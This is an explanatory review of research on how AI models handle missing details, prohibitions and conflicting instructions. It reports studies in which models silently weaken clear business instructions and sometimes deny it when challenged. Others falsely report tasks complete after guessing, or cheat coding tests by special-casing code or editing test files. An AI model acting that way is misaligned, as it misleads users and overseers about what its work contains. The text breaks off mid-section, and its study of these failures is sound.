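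Models often miss requirements that users don't state. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on scenarios with several such requirements. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all of them in 48.3% of scenarios. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) did so in 27.3%. Extra reasoning improved the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 1.5 percentage points, while the other models' scores stayed the same or fell slightly. All of these models are now about a year old.

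### When the request leaves out details

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking*, compared the effect of missing details with the effect of tone and style. Their test, SynthDCB, has agents operate simulated devices in a home, a car or a phone. Nine models were given the same 314 tasks, each written in eight styles. A rule generated the template version, such as "For Bedroom Lamp 1, set brightness to 20%", and another model rewrote it in the other seven styles. The direct version was "Set the bedroom lamp's brightness to 20%", and the colloquial one was "Turn that bedroom light down to 20%, will ya?" The implicit version, "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer", gave no number.

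Direct wording had the highest average success rate and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 7.0 percentage points over the template. Colloquial wording lowered scores slightly, and an irrelevant remark about the lamp looking old-fashioned made little difference for most models. Scores fell sharply only with implicit wording. GPT-6 Astra completed 81.2% of tasks in the template style but 44.9% in the implicit style.

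Measures that give partial credit fell much less. The share of device settings that Astra got right dropped by 22.8 points, from about 98% to about 75%, and its accuracy on questions dropped by 14.4 points. One reason task completion fell further is that a single miss fails the whole task, as with IFEval's prompts. Suppose a request involves three settings and errors in them are independent. All three are right 94% of the time if each is right 98% of the time, but only 42% of the time if each is right 75% of the time.

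The other reason is that Zhu and colleagues scored the implicit requests against the original targets. If the target was 20% and the model dimmed the lamp to 30%, it failed, although a user who asked for "a little dimmer" might have been happy with the result. No model could have known the target, and the scoring gave no credit for asking "How dim?" The 36-point drop therefore reflects how much information the wording removed more than how badly Astra interprets vague requests. The partial scores are probably closer to what a user would experience.

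Some of Astra's other failures were real misreadings. On tasks that asked for a list, it succeeded only 4.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Terra. In 129 of its 132 failed attempts, Astra submitted the correct list but added an extra answer. It had treated a fact it needed to look up along the way as a second question. For instance, someone who asks which lamps are brighter than the one in the hall doesn't necessarily want to know how bright the hall lamp is. A person would hardly notice the addition, but a program designed to receive only a list might not be able to use the reply.

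### Asking the user

A model can sometimes get a missing detail by asking the user for it. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this. It simulates 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe, and sets tasks that resemble the errands people give to an assistant. In one example, a woman asks her agent to answer her husband's email and move that evening's family dinner. None of her apps contains the time she would prefer, so the agent has to ask. Another model plays the user and answers direct questions but volunteers almost nothing.

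Twelve models, each run in five harnesses, attempted 100 tasks of this kind. A harness is the software that passes instructions to a model and carries out its actions. The prompt told the agents to look in the apps first and to ask for anything they couldn't find there, but in 29.5% of attempts the agent finished without getting any reply from the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, usually because a default choice happened to be right or something in the apps pointed to the right answer. When the agent did get a reply, it succeeded 50.5% of the time.

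GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. But models that consulted the user did not always ask the right question. Yang and colleagues read 30 of Claude Fable 5's first messages and found that 22 asked for the missing information. In some of the others, Fable 5 said the task was complete when it had only guessed.

The harness also affected whether a model asked the user for information. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls in a harness called OpenClaw, searching the apps for something only the user knew. In a bare harness, it asked the user and got the answer. OpenClaw's own guidance on searching may have encouraged the long search, but Yang and colleagues could not separate the effect of that guidance from the effects of OpenClaw's other features.

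Because Yang and colleagues designed all of these tasks so that the agent needed something from the user, the results don't show that models ask too rarely in general. An agent that asked about everything would lose no points for it on these tasks, but it would soon annoy a real user.

### Finishing the task but breaking an instruction

An agent can also get the result the user wanted while ignoring how the user wanted it done. In the dinner example, the agent has a standing instruction to text the husband after answering his email and ask him to check the reply. If the agent sends a good email but no text, it has broken the instruction even though it moved the dinner.

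MultiVerse scores task completion and instruction-following separately. About half of its tasks carry added instructions about how the agent should act or communicate, and an attempt at one of these succeeds only if the agent completes the task and follows the instructions. Among failed attempts at these tasks, 30.6% passed every check on the outcome and the final message but broke an instruction, so a test that checked only the outcome would have counted them as successes.

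Models most often broke instructions about the content and format of a reply, about when to ask and when to proceed without asking, and about procedure, such as avoiding redundant tool calls. Astra had the lowest violation rate for requirements about when to ask (1.1%), GLM 5.2 for procedure (10.0%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash for doing things in the right order (1.8%). DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest violation rate in all nine categories.

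The 30.6% figure probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use. The task writers started with tasks that a strong model could solve and added instructions until it failed, so they selected for this kind of failure. The scoring looks sound, since human reviewers agreed with all of the model judges' verdicts on instructions in the sample they checked. *OctoBench* (2026) found a similar gap in programming, where eight models were better at solving coding tasks than at following the rules that came with them.

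### Silent overrides

In these tests, a model that broke an instruction may have lost track of it. A more troubling possibility is a silent override, in which the model registers the instruction, disagrees with it and writes something else without telling the user. Suppose a company and its supplier have agreed that late payments will incur a fee of 2% a month, and an employee asks a model to draft a clause saying so. The model writes that late payments "may incur a reasonable fee". The clause is lawful and reads well, but it doesn't state what the companies agreed, and the employee may not notice.

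AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, measured how often this happens. He gave 15 models the same 145 lawful, clear business requests, once each, for 2,175 runs. The requests covered 12 business areas and included drafting negotiated payment terms, writing a personnel policy and updating a company's internal software. By AlShikh's standard, a model should write what the user requested or keep any suggested changes clearly separate from the main draft. A silent override occurs when the model weakens or alters the instruction without flagging the change.

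| Model | Silent overrides | Requests | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 145 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 145 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 | 145 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 | 145 | 12.4% |
| Other 11 models combined | 71 | 1,595 | 4.5% |

The rates for the two Claude models are, if anything, slightly low, because they include missing results as cases with no override. Excluding the missing results raises the rate to 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Fable 5.2, which implies that about 11 results were missing for Opus 5.5 and about 25 for Fable 5.2.

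When AlShikh compared the models request by request, even the gap between Claude and Gemini 4 Neon was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap was widest in four areas. In legal work, the two Claude models overrode 70.8% of instructions and the other 13 models overrode 19.9%. In sensitive personnel matters, healthcare operations and financial management, the Claude models' rates were between 65% and 67%, while the others' were between 5% and 7%. Each Claude percentage is based on only about two dozen replies, because there were about a dozen requests per area. If the areas were of similar size, these four produced about three fifths of all the Claude overrides. In all four, a careless document could do real harm, so the overrides may have been a form of caution.

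The rates also depend on what counts as weakening an instruction. Readers may disagree, for example, about whether "subject to applicable law" is a material change to a contract or standard drafting. That could help explain why the other models also had an unusually high rate in legal work. But a strict definition should raise every model's rate, so strictness alone would not explain why two models from one company had rates so far above the rest. The definition could explain that gap if it happened to penalize something particular to Claude's style, such as a habit of adding qualifications.

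AlShikh then challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides over four turns of conversation. In 75.4% of these conversations, Claude conceded outright that it had put its own view ahead of the instruction. In another 20.0%, it avoided the question, denied having changed anything or left its caveats in place. The admissions are weak evidence about why the drafts changed, since models often agree with a user who accuses them of something. The denials are worrying because they could mislead even a user who had spotted the change about what the draft contained.

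AlShikh probably has a commercial interest in the result. He appears to be the Waseem Alshikh whom Contrary Research lists as co-founder and chief technology officer of Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. Writer's *The agentic AI governance playbook* promotes its own Palmyra models and warns businesses against sending sensitive data to other companies' models "with little transparency or control". A finding that a rival's best models quietly rewrite business documents supports that pitch. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, especially since choosing the requests and defining an override involve judgment.

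Anthropic responded to related complaints a few days before the study came out. Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, reports that the company attributed some recent cases to overcaution, which would fit the pattern across business areas. Anthropic also said that the original Fable 5 had research safeguards it had not disclosed to users, and that it removed them in June.

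Opus 5.5 does disclose problems in some settings. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions, 60 times each, on coding tasks with a conflict built into the tests. An agent could cheat by writing a special case into the code or by changing the test file. Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it disclosed the conflict in 96.7% of its attempts. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cheated every time and never disclosed it.

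Taken with AlShikh's results, this suggests that a model's openness depends heavily on the kind of task. Recent Claude models may have had a lot of training on reporting problems with code and much less on reporting changes to a contract. A failing test may also be easier to recognize as something to report than a softer phrase chosen while drafting. Both explanations are speculative.

### When a model should ask, flag or depart from the words

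Developers disagree about how much weight a model should give to a user's exact words. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of OpenAI's guidance for its models. Within boundaries that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. On this view, instructions are very strong evidence of what someone wants, but other evidence can occasionally outweigh them. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment for situations that the instructions don't cover.

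Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct is stricter. It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027.

The two policies partly address different situations. OpenAI's approach is more helpful when a request is vague. If a user asks for the light to be "a little dimmer", there is no rule to work around, and a model that refused to act without an exact figure would be useless. Microsoft's approach is more helpful when an instruction is clear but prevents the result the user wants. If an agent may not spend more than $200 on a flight and the cheapest one costs $210, it might reason that the user values the trip more than the extra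 ten dollars, and it might well be right. But the user set the limit to avoid relying on that kind of reasoning.

Following instructions strictly can also cause problems, because users are sometimes wrong. A programmer who misdiagnoses a bug, for example, would rather have working code than a model that follows the mistaken instruction. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jaiswal and colleagues gave five models 538 programming problems, once with a correct instruction and once with a deliberately incorrect one. All five, including GPT-5-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, systematically followed the incorrect instructions.

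Whether to ask about a missing detail is largely a matter of cost. Let p be the probability that the model's guess is right, L the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and c the cost of being interrupted by a question. A guess costs the user (1 − p) × L on average, so it is better to ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

If a wrong brightness takes the user five seconds to fix and answering a question takes about as long, the model should just dim the lamp. If a wrong dinner time would take an hour to sort out and the model has a one in four chance of guessing it, guessing wastes 45 minutes on average, so a one-minute question is well worth asking. A model that overestimates its chance of guessing correctly will ask too rarely, which may partly explain what happened in MultiVerse.

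L also depends on whether the user can see the guess. If the agent adds "I suggested 7 p.m., since your calendar is free then", the user can correct it. If it says only that it has answered the email, the user may not notice the mistake until relatives arrive at the wrong time. Stating an assumption takes one sentence, so it usually makes sense even when asking a question first would not.

The same reasoning counts strongly against silent overrides. Departing from an instruction is defensible when the request itself shows that the user meant something else, as it did with Opus 4.6 and the malware reminder. It is harder to defend when the words are clear and the model's only basis is a view of what the user should want. In the payment example, the fee came from a negotiation that the model has no information about, and the employee will probably send the draft on, believing that it contains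 the agreed terms.

When a request seems unfair or unsafe for other people, a model can object openly, put a warning beside the draft or decline to write it. These responses let the user reconsider or supply context the model lacked. A hidden change does not, and it leaves the user responsible for a document they did not ask for. This is true even when the change may help someone, such as a softened personnel policy that may be fairer to staff or an extra caution in a clinic's procedures that may protect a patient.

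OpenAI's guidance leaves room for judgment but lists honesty and transparency among its five main values. Under Anthropic's own constitution, Claude should express disagreement through channels that the people it works for would endorse, rather than by acting on its own. Silent overrides therefore appear to go against the policy of the company whose models produced the most of them.

Flagging changes also has drawbacks. If every draft carried a warning, users would soon tire of the warnings and stop reading them. A warning inside the draft can also spoil a document that someone wants to send straight away. The first problem is manageable if models flag only changes that would matter to the user, and AlShikh's standard of keeping suggestions separate from the main text deals with the second.

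Recent models can report what they haven't done when the task gives them a clear way to do so. SynthDCB includes 101 requests that an agent can only partly carry out, such as adjusting a lamp and a device that doesn't exist. To pass, the agent must do what it can and file a report explaining why it could not do the rest. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.0% of these tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 96.0%, compared with 59.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

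## Why "do not" instructions fail

Models sometimes break prohibitions, which are instructions not to do or mention something. This happens even with an instruction like "Don't mention the price", which leaves out no detail and which a model has no obvious reason to override. Two popular explanations have some evidence behind them, but neither explains most failures. One is that language models cannot understand the word "not". The other is that naming a thing makes the model mention it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

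### Understanding a negated sentence and obeying a prohibition

"What is not the capital of Spain?" contains a negation, which changes which answers are correct. "Tell me about Spain, but don't mention Madrid" contains a prohibition, which keeps the topic the same but limits what the reply may say. A model might understand the prohibition well enough to spot "Madrid" in someone else's text, yet still write the word because it is so likely in a passage about Spain. Another model might misread negated questions but obey the prohibition, because there is plenty to say about Spain without its capital.

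Early language models were bad at negation. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) gave several of them sentences with a missing word to fill in. Google's BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in BERT's training text. When they trained BERT to label sentences in a small artificial language as true or false, it labeled new sentences perfectly, so it could learn negation from the right examples.

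Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, asked GPT-3 and other models for the correct answer to a question and, separately, for an incorrect one. Larger models did better on the first request and worse on the second, and the average of the two stayed at about 50%. A model that gives the same answer to both requests will always get exactly one of them right. The larger models probably ignored the negation just as the smaller ones did, and did worse on the second request because they picked the correct answer more often. *Beyond Positive Scaling*, a 2023 follow-up, found that scores on negated questions can fall and then rise again as models and prompting methods improve.

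Recent models still make this mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six datasets. When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time, and the rates for the eight models tested ranged from 37% to 71%. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were confident in it. But people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model that answers "Madrid" may be treating the "not" as a slip, so these figures don't show how often models misread "not" in ordinary sentences.

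Misreading a negation can matter more when a user asks for a judgment. *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, an audit from January 2026, presented models with moral dilemmas. When told that someone should do something, such as rob a store, open-source models endorsed the action 29% of the time. When told that the person should *not* do it, they disagreed 80% of the time, which amounts to endorsing the action. Some of these replies may be ambiguous, since a plain "no" can also confirm a negative statement. Commercial models did better on average but were also affected. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, a related audit, found that American commercial models' endorsement rate in a robbery dilemma rose from 40% to 98% under simple negation.

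The word "not" can still have an effect inside a model that fails in this way. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six small open models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong continuation. The models gave the right one the higher probability only 45% to 58% of the time, which is about chance. But adding the negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases. For example, "bird" might go from 50 times as likely as the right continuation to three times as likely, so the model would still favor "bird".

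Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens. In the later layers, attention favored words that usually go together, such as "fly" and "bird". Switching it off from a well-chosen layer onward raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%.

Yoon and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 3 12B. One of its attention heads, components that draw information from other words in the text, helps retrieve the answer by attending to words such as "Spain". This head's attention to those words fell from 36% to 9% when the model handled the negation correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated its original answer. Yoon and colleagues then trained the model to make a larger correction when it was more confident of the original answer. On five datasets not used in training, the share of answers that changed under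 negation rose from 47% to 85%.

### How semantic pressure predicts violations

Prohibitions can fail in the same way, by having an effect that is too weak. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how likely Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, was to use a word before anyone forbade it, and how often the model still used the word after the ban.

Each of the 2,500 prompts has one natural single-word answer. The prompts include facts ("The capital of France is ___"), idioms ("Spill the ___"), and surreal sentences in which the missing word is harder to guess. Rana accepted a prompt only if another model gave the intended answer without having seen it. Qwen then received each prompt in two versions. The first included an instruction to answer with exactly one English word. The second added a ban on the natural answer, such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your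 answer." Qwen answered each version with the ban 16 times, for a total of 40,000 samples.

Semantic pressure, or P₀, is the probability that the answer's first word is the forbidden word when the prompt contains no ban. For a word X,

P₀ = Σ P(v | prompt) × P(word ends | prompt, v)

where the sum runs over the ways v of writing X, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", with and without a space in front. The second factor is there so that "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". If a model would answer "Paris" with probability 0.85 and "paris" with probability 0.02, P₀ is 0.87.

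Rana then fitted a curve to the 40,000 samples:

p(violation) = sigmoid(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. At P₀ = 0.1, z is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and the predicted violation rate is about 6%. At P₀ = 0.9, z is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, and the predicted rate is about 39%. The table compares the predicted rate at the middle of each range with Qwen's actual violation rate.

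| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Predicted at midpoint | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17% | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 39% | 44% |

The measured rates at the two ends are slightly more extreme than predicted, probably because many prompts in those ranges have a P₀ close to 0 or 1 rather than to the midpoint of the range. The curve gives 5% at P₀ = 0 and 45% at P₀ = 1.

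Pressure predicts the average violation rate well for a large group of prompts, but much less well for any single prompt. Some prompts with very high pressure produced no violations in 16 attempts, while others produced violations almost every time. The ban also made the forbidden word less common. Averaged over all the prompts, the word had a probability of about 49% without the ban and appeared in about 23% of the samples with it.

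### Where the ban takes effect

Rana next compared the 1,876 prompts on which Qwen obeyed the ban with the 624 on which it didn't, judging each by the reply Qwen gives when it always picks the most likely token. Suppression is the amount by which the ban lowers the word's probability, P₀ − P₁, where P₁ is the probability with the ban in place. For prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, suppression averaged 0.90 when Qwen obeyed and only 0.19 when it didn't.

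Part of this gap exists by definition, as Rana points out, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word is still likely. It is more informative to look at where in the model the two groups separate.

Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. A technique called the logit lens takes the activations after any layer and works out which word the model would choose if it stopped there. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had a probability near zero in every case. Without the ban, it then rose in the same way in both groups, reaching 0.93 or 0.94 at the end for high-pressure prompts. With the ban, the groups separated between layers 22 and 27. In failures the probability kept rising and reached 0.86. In successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22. (These figures don't match the suppression figures exactly, partly because the logit lens follows only the word's first token,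 which can also begin other words.)

Besides attention, each layer has one other main part, a feed-forward network that processes the result at each position separately. Rana calculated how much each part added to the forbidden word's logit, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. For high-pressure prompts with the ban in place, the contributions at layer 27 were:

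| | Feed-forward network | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Failures | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Attention lowered the word's score, but the feed-forward network raised it by much more, even when Qwen went on to obey. The feed-forward network raised the score by about 2.8 points less when Qwen obeyed than when it disobeyed, while attention's effect differed by about 0.4 points. All else equal, 2.8 extra points make a word's odds about 16 times as high.

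To test cause and effect, Rana used activation patching on 250 prompts, running each with the ban but replacing the activations after one layer, at the position where the answer begins, with those from a run without the ban. Replacements up to layer 17 made no difference. When the model had obeyed the ban, later replacements raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. When the model had disobeyed, they lowered it by as much as 0.15, so in those cases the late activations made the word more likely with the ban than without it.

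Two features of the method limit these results. Replacing the activations after the last layer restores the answer Qwen would have given without the ban, so the 0.38 repeats the earlier suppression result. The results from earlier layers are more informative and suggest that successful suppression happens very late in the model. The result for failures also depends on Rana's patching sample, which had equal numbers of failures from each range of pressure. Among all failures, 70% were in the highest range, where the ban usually lowered the word's probability slightly. The sample therefore overstates how often a ban backfires.

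### Whether naming a word makes the model say it

Mentioning a word can make a model more likely to use it. When Kassner and Schütze put "Talk?" in front of "Birds can", BERT's completion changed from "fly" to "talk". Such effects often persisted even when 20 irrelevant sentences separated the added word from the prompt. Researchers call this priming, and a "do not" instruction that names what it forbids might have the same effect.

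In Rana's experiment, the ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures (about 170) and 13% of successes (about 240). Qwen therefore still obeyed in most of the cases where the ban made the word more likely, often because the word remained unlikely anyway. These counts include even tiny increases, so a few of the cases are probably numerical noise. In the other 73% of failures, the ban lowered the probability too little or left it about the same.

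Priming matters most for words that were unlikely to begin with. Among prompts with a pressure below 0.2, the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average in the 62 failures and lowered it by 0.02 in the 942 successes. Overall, the ban had almost no average effect on these words, but it occasionally backfired badly. It may backfire because, when a surreal sentence has no obvious ending, the model favors the only candidate named in the prompt.

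Rana also tested whether models fail because they pay more attention to the forbidden word than to the "Do not". Qwen did this in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so the pattern cannot explain why some prompts fail. The first version of the paper had not checked how common its warning signs were in successes. Rana corrected this and several other errors in the second version, and reran every experiment.

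In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) argue more strongly for priming. They told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. It was usually higher soon after the instruction than after the longest passages, a difference they call "ironic rebound". But a word generally becomes less likely the further back it was last mentioned, whether the prompt asked the model to avoid it or use it. To show that the ban itself made the word more likely, they would need to compare the results with those from the same prompt without the ban. They ran such a condition but didn't use it in their main result. Some of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, were also never trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B was, and it showed little or no rebound.

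Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, did make that comparison. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for descriptions, for example of an arctic environment, with and without an instruction not to mention a concept, such as "Do not mention white bear." The model named the concept in 10% of its replies with no instruction and in 12.3% when an unrelated concept was banned. When the concept itself was banned, the model never named it, which is the opposite of what the white bear theory predicts. The zero may be misleading, because they report excluding replies that contained the forbidden concept from their analyses of this condition, and it is unclear whether they did so before or after the count.

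Replies that avoided the banned word were still slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than replies to a prompt that never mentioned it. When the prompt ruled out self-harm, for instance, the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. A classifier could also detect the concept in the model's internal activations, but this doesn't show that the concept influenced the reply.

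### Taboo

Qwen's task was unusually hard because it had to answer with a single word, and the ban removed the only good one. If someone asks for the capital of France in one word and forbids "Paris", the model must either break the ban or give a bad answer. Most real prohibitions still allow a good answer. For example, a summary of a report can be excellent without mentioning the price.

The party game Taboo is closer to that situation. A player describes a word for others to guess, without using five related words printed on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) transcribed 194 cards from an Italian edition and gave them to two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b. The models could write up to 30 words and also had to avoid words with the same root as a forbidden one. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules. A description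 also failed if it used the word being described, although the prompt didn't mention this rule.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models not told of the forbidden words | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Prompt forbids the words | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Software blocks the words from the start | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Software checks each finished word | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |

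A simple instruction was therefore enough to make the models comply most of the time. People also break the rules sometimes. When eight volunteers played the same game, 97.5% of their carefully written descriptions avoided the forbidden words and related words, but only 82.1% of their spontaneous ones did.

Reasoning seems to have helped gpt-oss-20b a great deal, perhaps because the model could go back over a draft. It used a forbidden word exactly as printed in 16.0% of descriptions without reasoning and in 1.0% with it. But some of the improvement may come from a repetition penalty, which Candussio and colleagues applied only when the model reasoned, to stop it from looping. Such a penalty makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared, and in common software that includes tokens in the prompt, where the forbidden words appeared.

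Instead of relying on an instruction, software can block forbidden words as the model generates text. The stricter version sets to zero the probability of every token that could begin a forbidden word or a related one. This can block far too many tokens. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", and because "per" and "la" are the ordinary Italian words for "for" and "the", the software blocked 2,171 tokens. The gentler version lets the model finish each word, checks it, and goes back to choose again if the word breaks the rules.

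Both versions almost eliminated forbidden words, but gpt-oss-20b then gave away the answer more often. Without reasoning, it used the word on the card in 3.1% of descriptions when the prompt forbade the related words and in 17.5% when software blocked them. Blocking a word doesn't remove the model's tendency to write something like it. The blocked word's probability moves to other likely words, which in a description of a carpenter may well include "carpenter".

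Descriptions that followed the rules were not always useful either. Volunteers guessed the word from a model's description 23% of the time when the prompt had told the model which words to avoid, and 38% of the time when software had blocked those words. They guessed 85% of the words from descriptions written by other volunteers. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model told to avoid certain words becomes overcautious and leaves out too much. But in one of the blocking conditions, Gemma wrongly described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, such as a tear.

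### Robots that do what they are told not to do

The highest failure rates come from robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces NegaBench, a simulated test with ten scenarios whose instructions exclude something, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". The robot has to complete the task without touching what the instruction excludes.

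A robot control model called π0.5 succeeded on 92.77% of ordinary instructions and 2.60% of negated ones. It seems to have treated the object named in the instruction as the one to pick up, even when told not to. That was correct in almost all the demonstrations it learned from, because people who record training data for robots say "pick up the hamburger" and not "pick up anything but the chips". Clumsiness cannot explain the difference, since the movements were the same. Ignoring the instruction could not easily explain it either, since a robot picking at random from chips, fries and a hamburger would avoid the chips two times out of three.

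Li and colleagues fixed most of this without recording any new demonstrations. They paired each negated instruction with positive ones that would satisfy it, such as "place the hamburger on the plate". They trained a small set of extra parameters so that the model processed the image under the negated instruction as it did under the positive one. The success rate on negated instructions rose to 88.45%, while the rate on ordinary instructions stayed at 92.51%. Training on demonstrations of negated tasks gave almost the same result (88.60%) but took 180 hours instead of under five. With a physical robot arm, the method raised success on negated instructions from 12.4% to 88.8% over 250 trials.

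Two other robot models improved less, from 1.05% to 57.75% and from 15.40% to 63.30%. It is also unclear how far the new ability extends, because the method adapts a model to a chosen set of negated instructions. For example, a robot that has learned what to do when told "except the chips" may not understand "except" in other instructions.

### Why the failure rates differ so much

For the language models, it helps to compare how often forbidden content appeared with and without a prohibition.

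| Test | Without prohibition | With prohibition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-word answers, pressure 0.8 to 1 (Qwen2.5 7B) | at least 80% | 44% |
| Taboo (gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning) | 70% | 25% |
| Taboo (Gemma 3 4B) | 64% | 7% |
| Taboo (gpt-oss-20b, reasoning) | 63% | 1.5% |
| Descriptions of scenes (Llama 3.1 8B) | 10% | 0% |

The prohibition reduced the forbidden content in every row, and violations were most common where the content had been most likely without it. This is consistent with semantic pressure. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern. Models followed more than 99% of constraints that matched how they usually write code, but about nine percentage points fewer of those that went against it.

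Pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because the three Taboo rows start at similar levels and end far apart. Having an acceptable alternative probably matters too. Gemma could describe a carpenter in many ways, while Qwen had no other good word for the capital of France. The gpt-oss-20b results suggest that being able to check a draft also helps, although the repetition penalty makes it uncertain how much. Training matters most for the robots, because π0.5 had been trained on hardly any requests to leave something out, while chat models have been trained on many.

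These comparisons involve different models and tasks, so they cannot show how much each factor contributes. Rana's curve comes from one small model giving one-word answers, so its exact numbers should not be applied to a leading model that writes a page of text. Rana suggests that prohibitions might work better if they didn't name the forbidden word, but did not test this.

Recent frontier models can also fail a prohibition for reasons that have little to do with pressure. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, published in August 2026, includes a test in which models must write without using a certain letter, which is awkward for a system that processes tokens rather than letters. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, but in 443 of those cases it declined the task as infeasible and used the letter in its explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 146 times, including 46 in which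 it used the letter while restating the rule. Ordinary violations in the text itself made up 566 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 628 failures, but only eight of GPT-5.5's 58. A program that searches for the letter would count all of these failures as the same mistake.

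## Which of two conflicting instructions wins

Suppose a company uses the system message to tell an assistant to write field names in camelCase (accountNumber), but a programmer using the assistant asks for snake_case (account_number). Each instruction is clear and easy to follow on its own, but the assistant can't follow both.

The model could follow the first instruction, or treat the later one as a correction. It could follow the company's instruction because system messages rank above user messages. It could also ask the programmer which spelling to use, or pick one and say which instruction it has set aside. The best response depends on facts the model may not have. If another program will read the file, a wrong field name could make that program fail, but a house style might allow exceptions.

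(A new instruction can also conflict with the pattern of the model's own earlier replies, which is mainly a problem in long conversations.)

### A ranking of sources

The usual answer to such conflicts is the instruction hierarchy. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed that system messages take priority over user messages, and user messages over third-party material such as web pages and tool outputs.

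A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If a system message sets up an assistant to sell cars and the user asks for replies in Spanish, the assistant should use Spanish. If the user asks it to explain the Navier–Stokes equation, it should not comply, even though the system message doesn't mention physics. Wallace and colleagues want the model to ignore incompatible instructions if possible and otherwise refuse to comply.

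They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, a model wrote a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" and split it into "write a poem", "use spanish" and "use 20 lines". The researchers placed these pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply as it would to the whole request. For incompatible instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. With the field names, a model trained this way would produce a file in camelCase that never mentions snake_case.

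The main purpose of the training was to protect models from deliberate manipulation, and most of the results concern that. The training also caused the model to sometimes ignore or refuse harmless requests.

The ranking does not settle every conflict, even for a model that follows it perfectly. Two contradictory lines in the same user message have the same rank. An instruction in a system message may be a firm rule or a default that the company would let users change, and the wording often doesn't show which.

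### How often models follow the ranking

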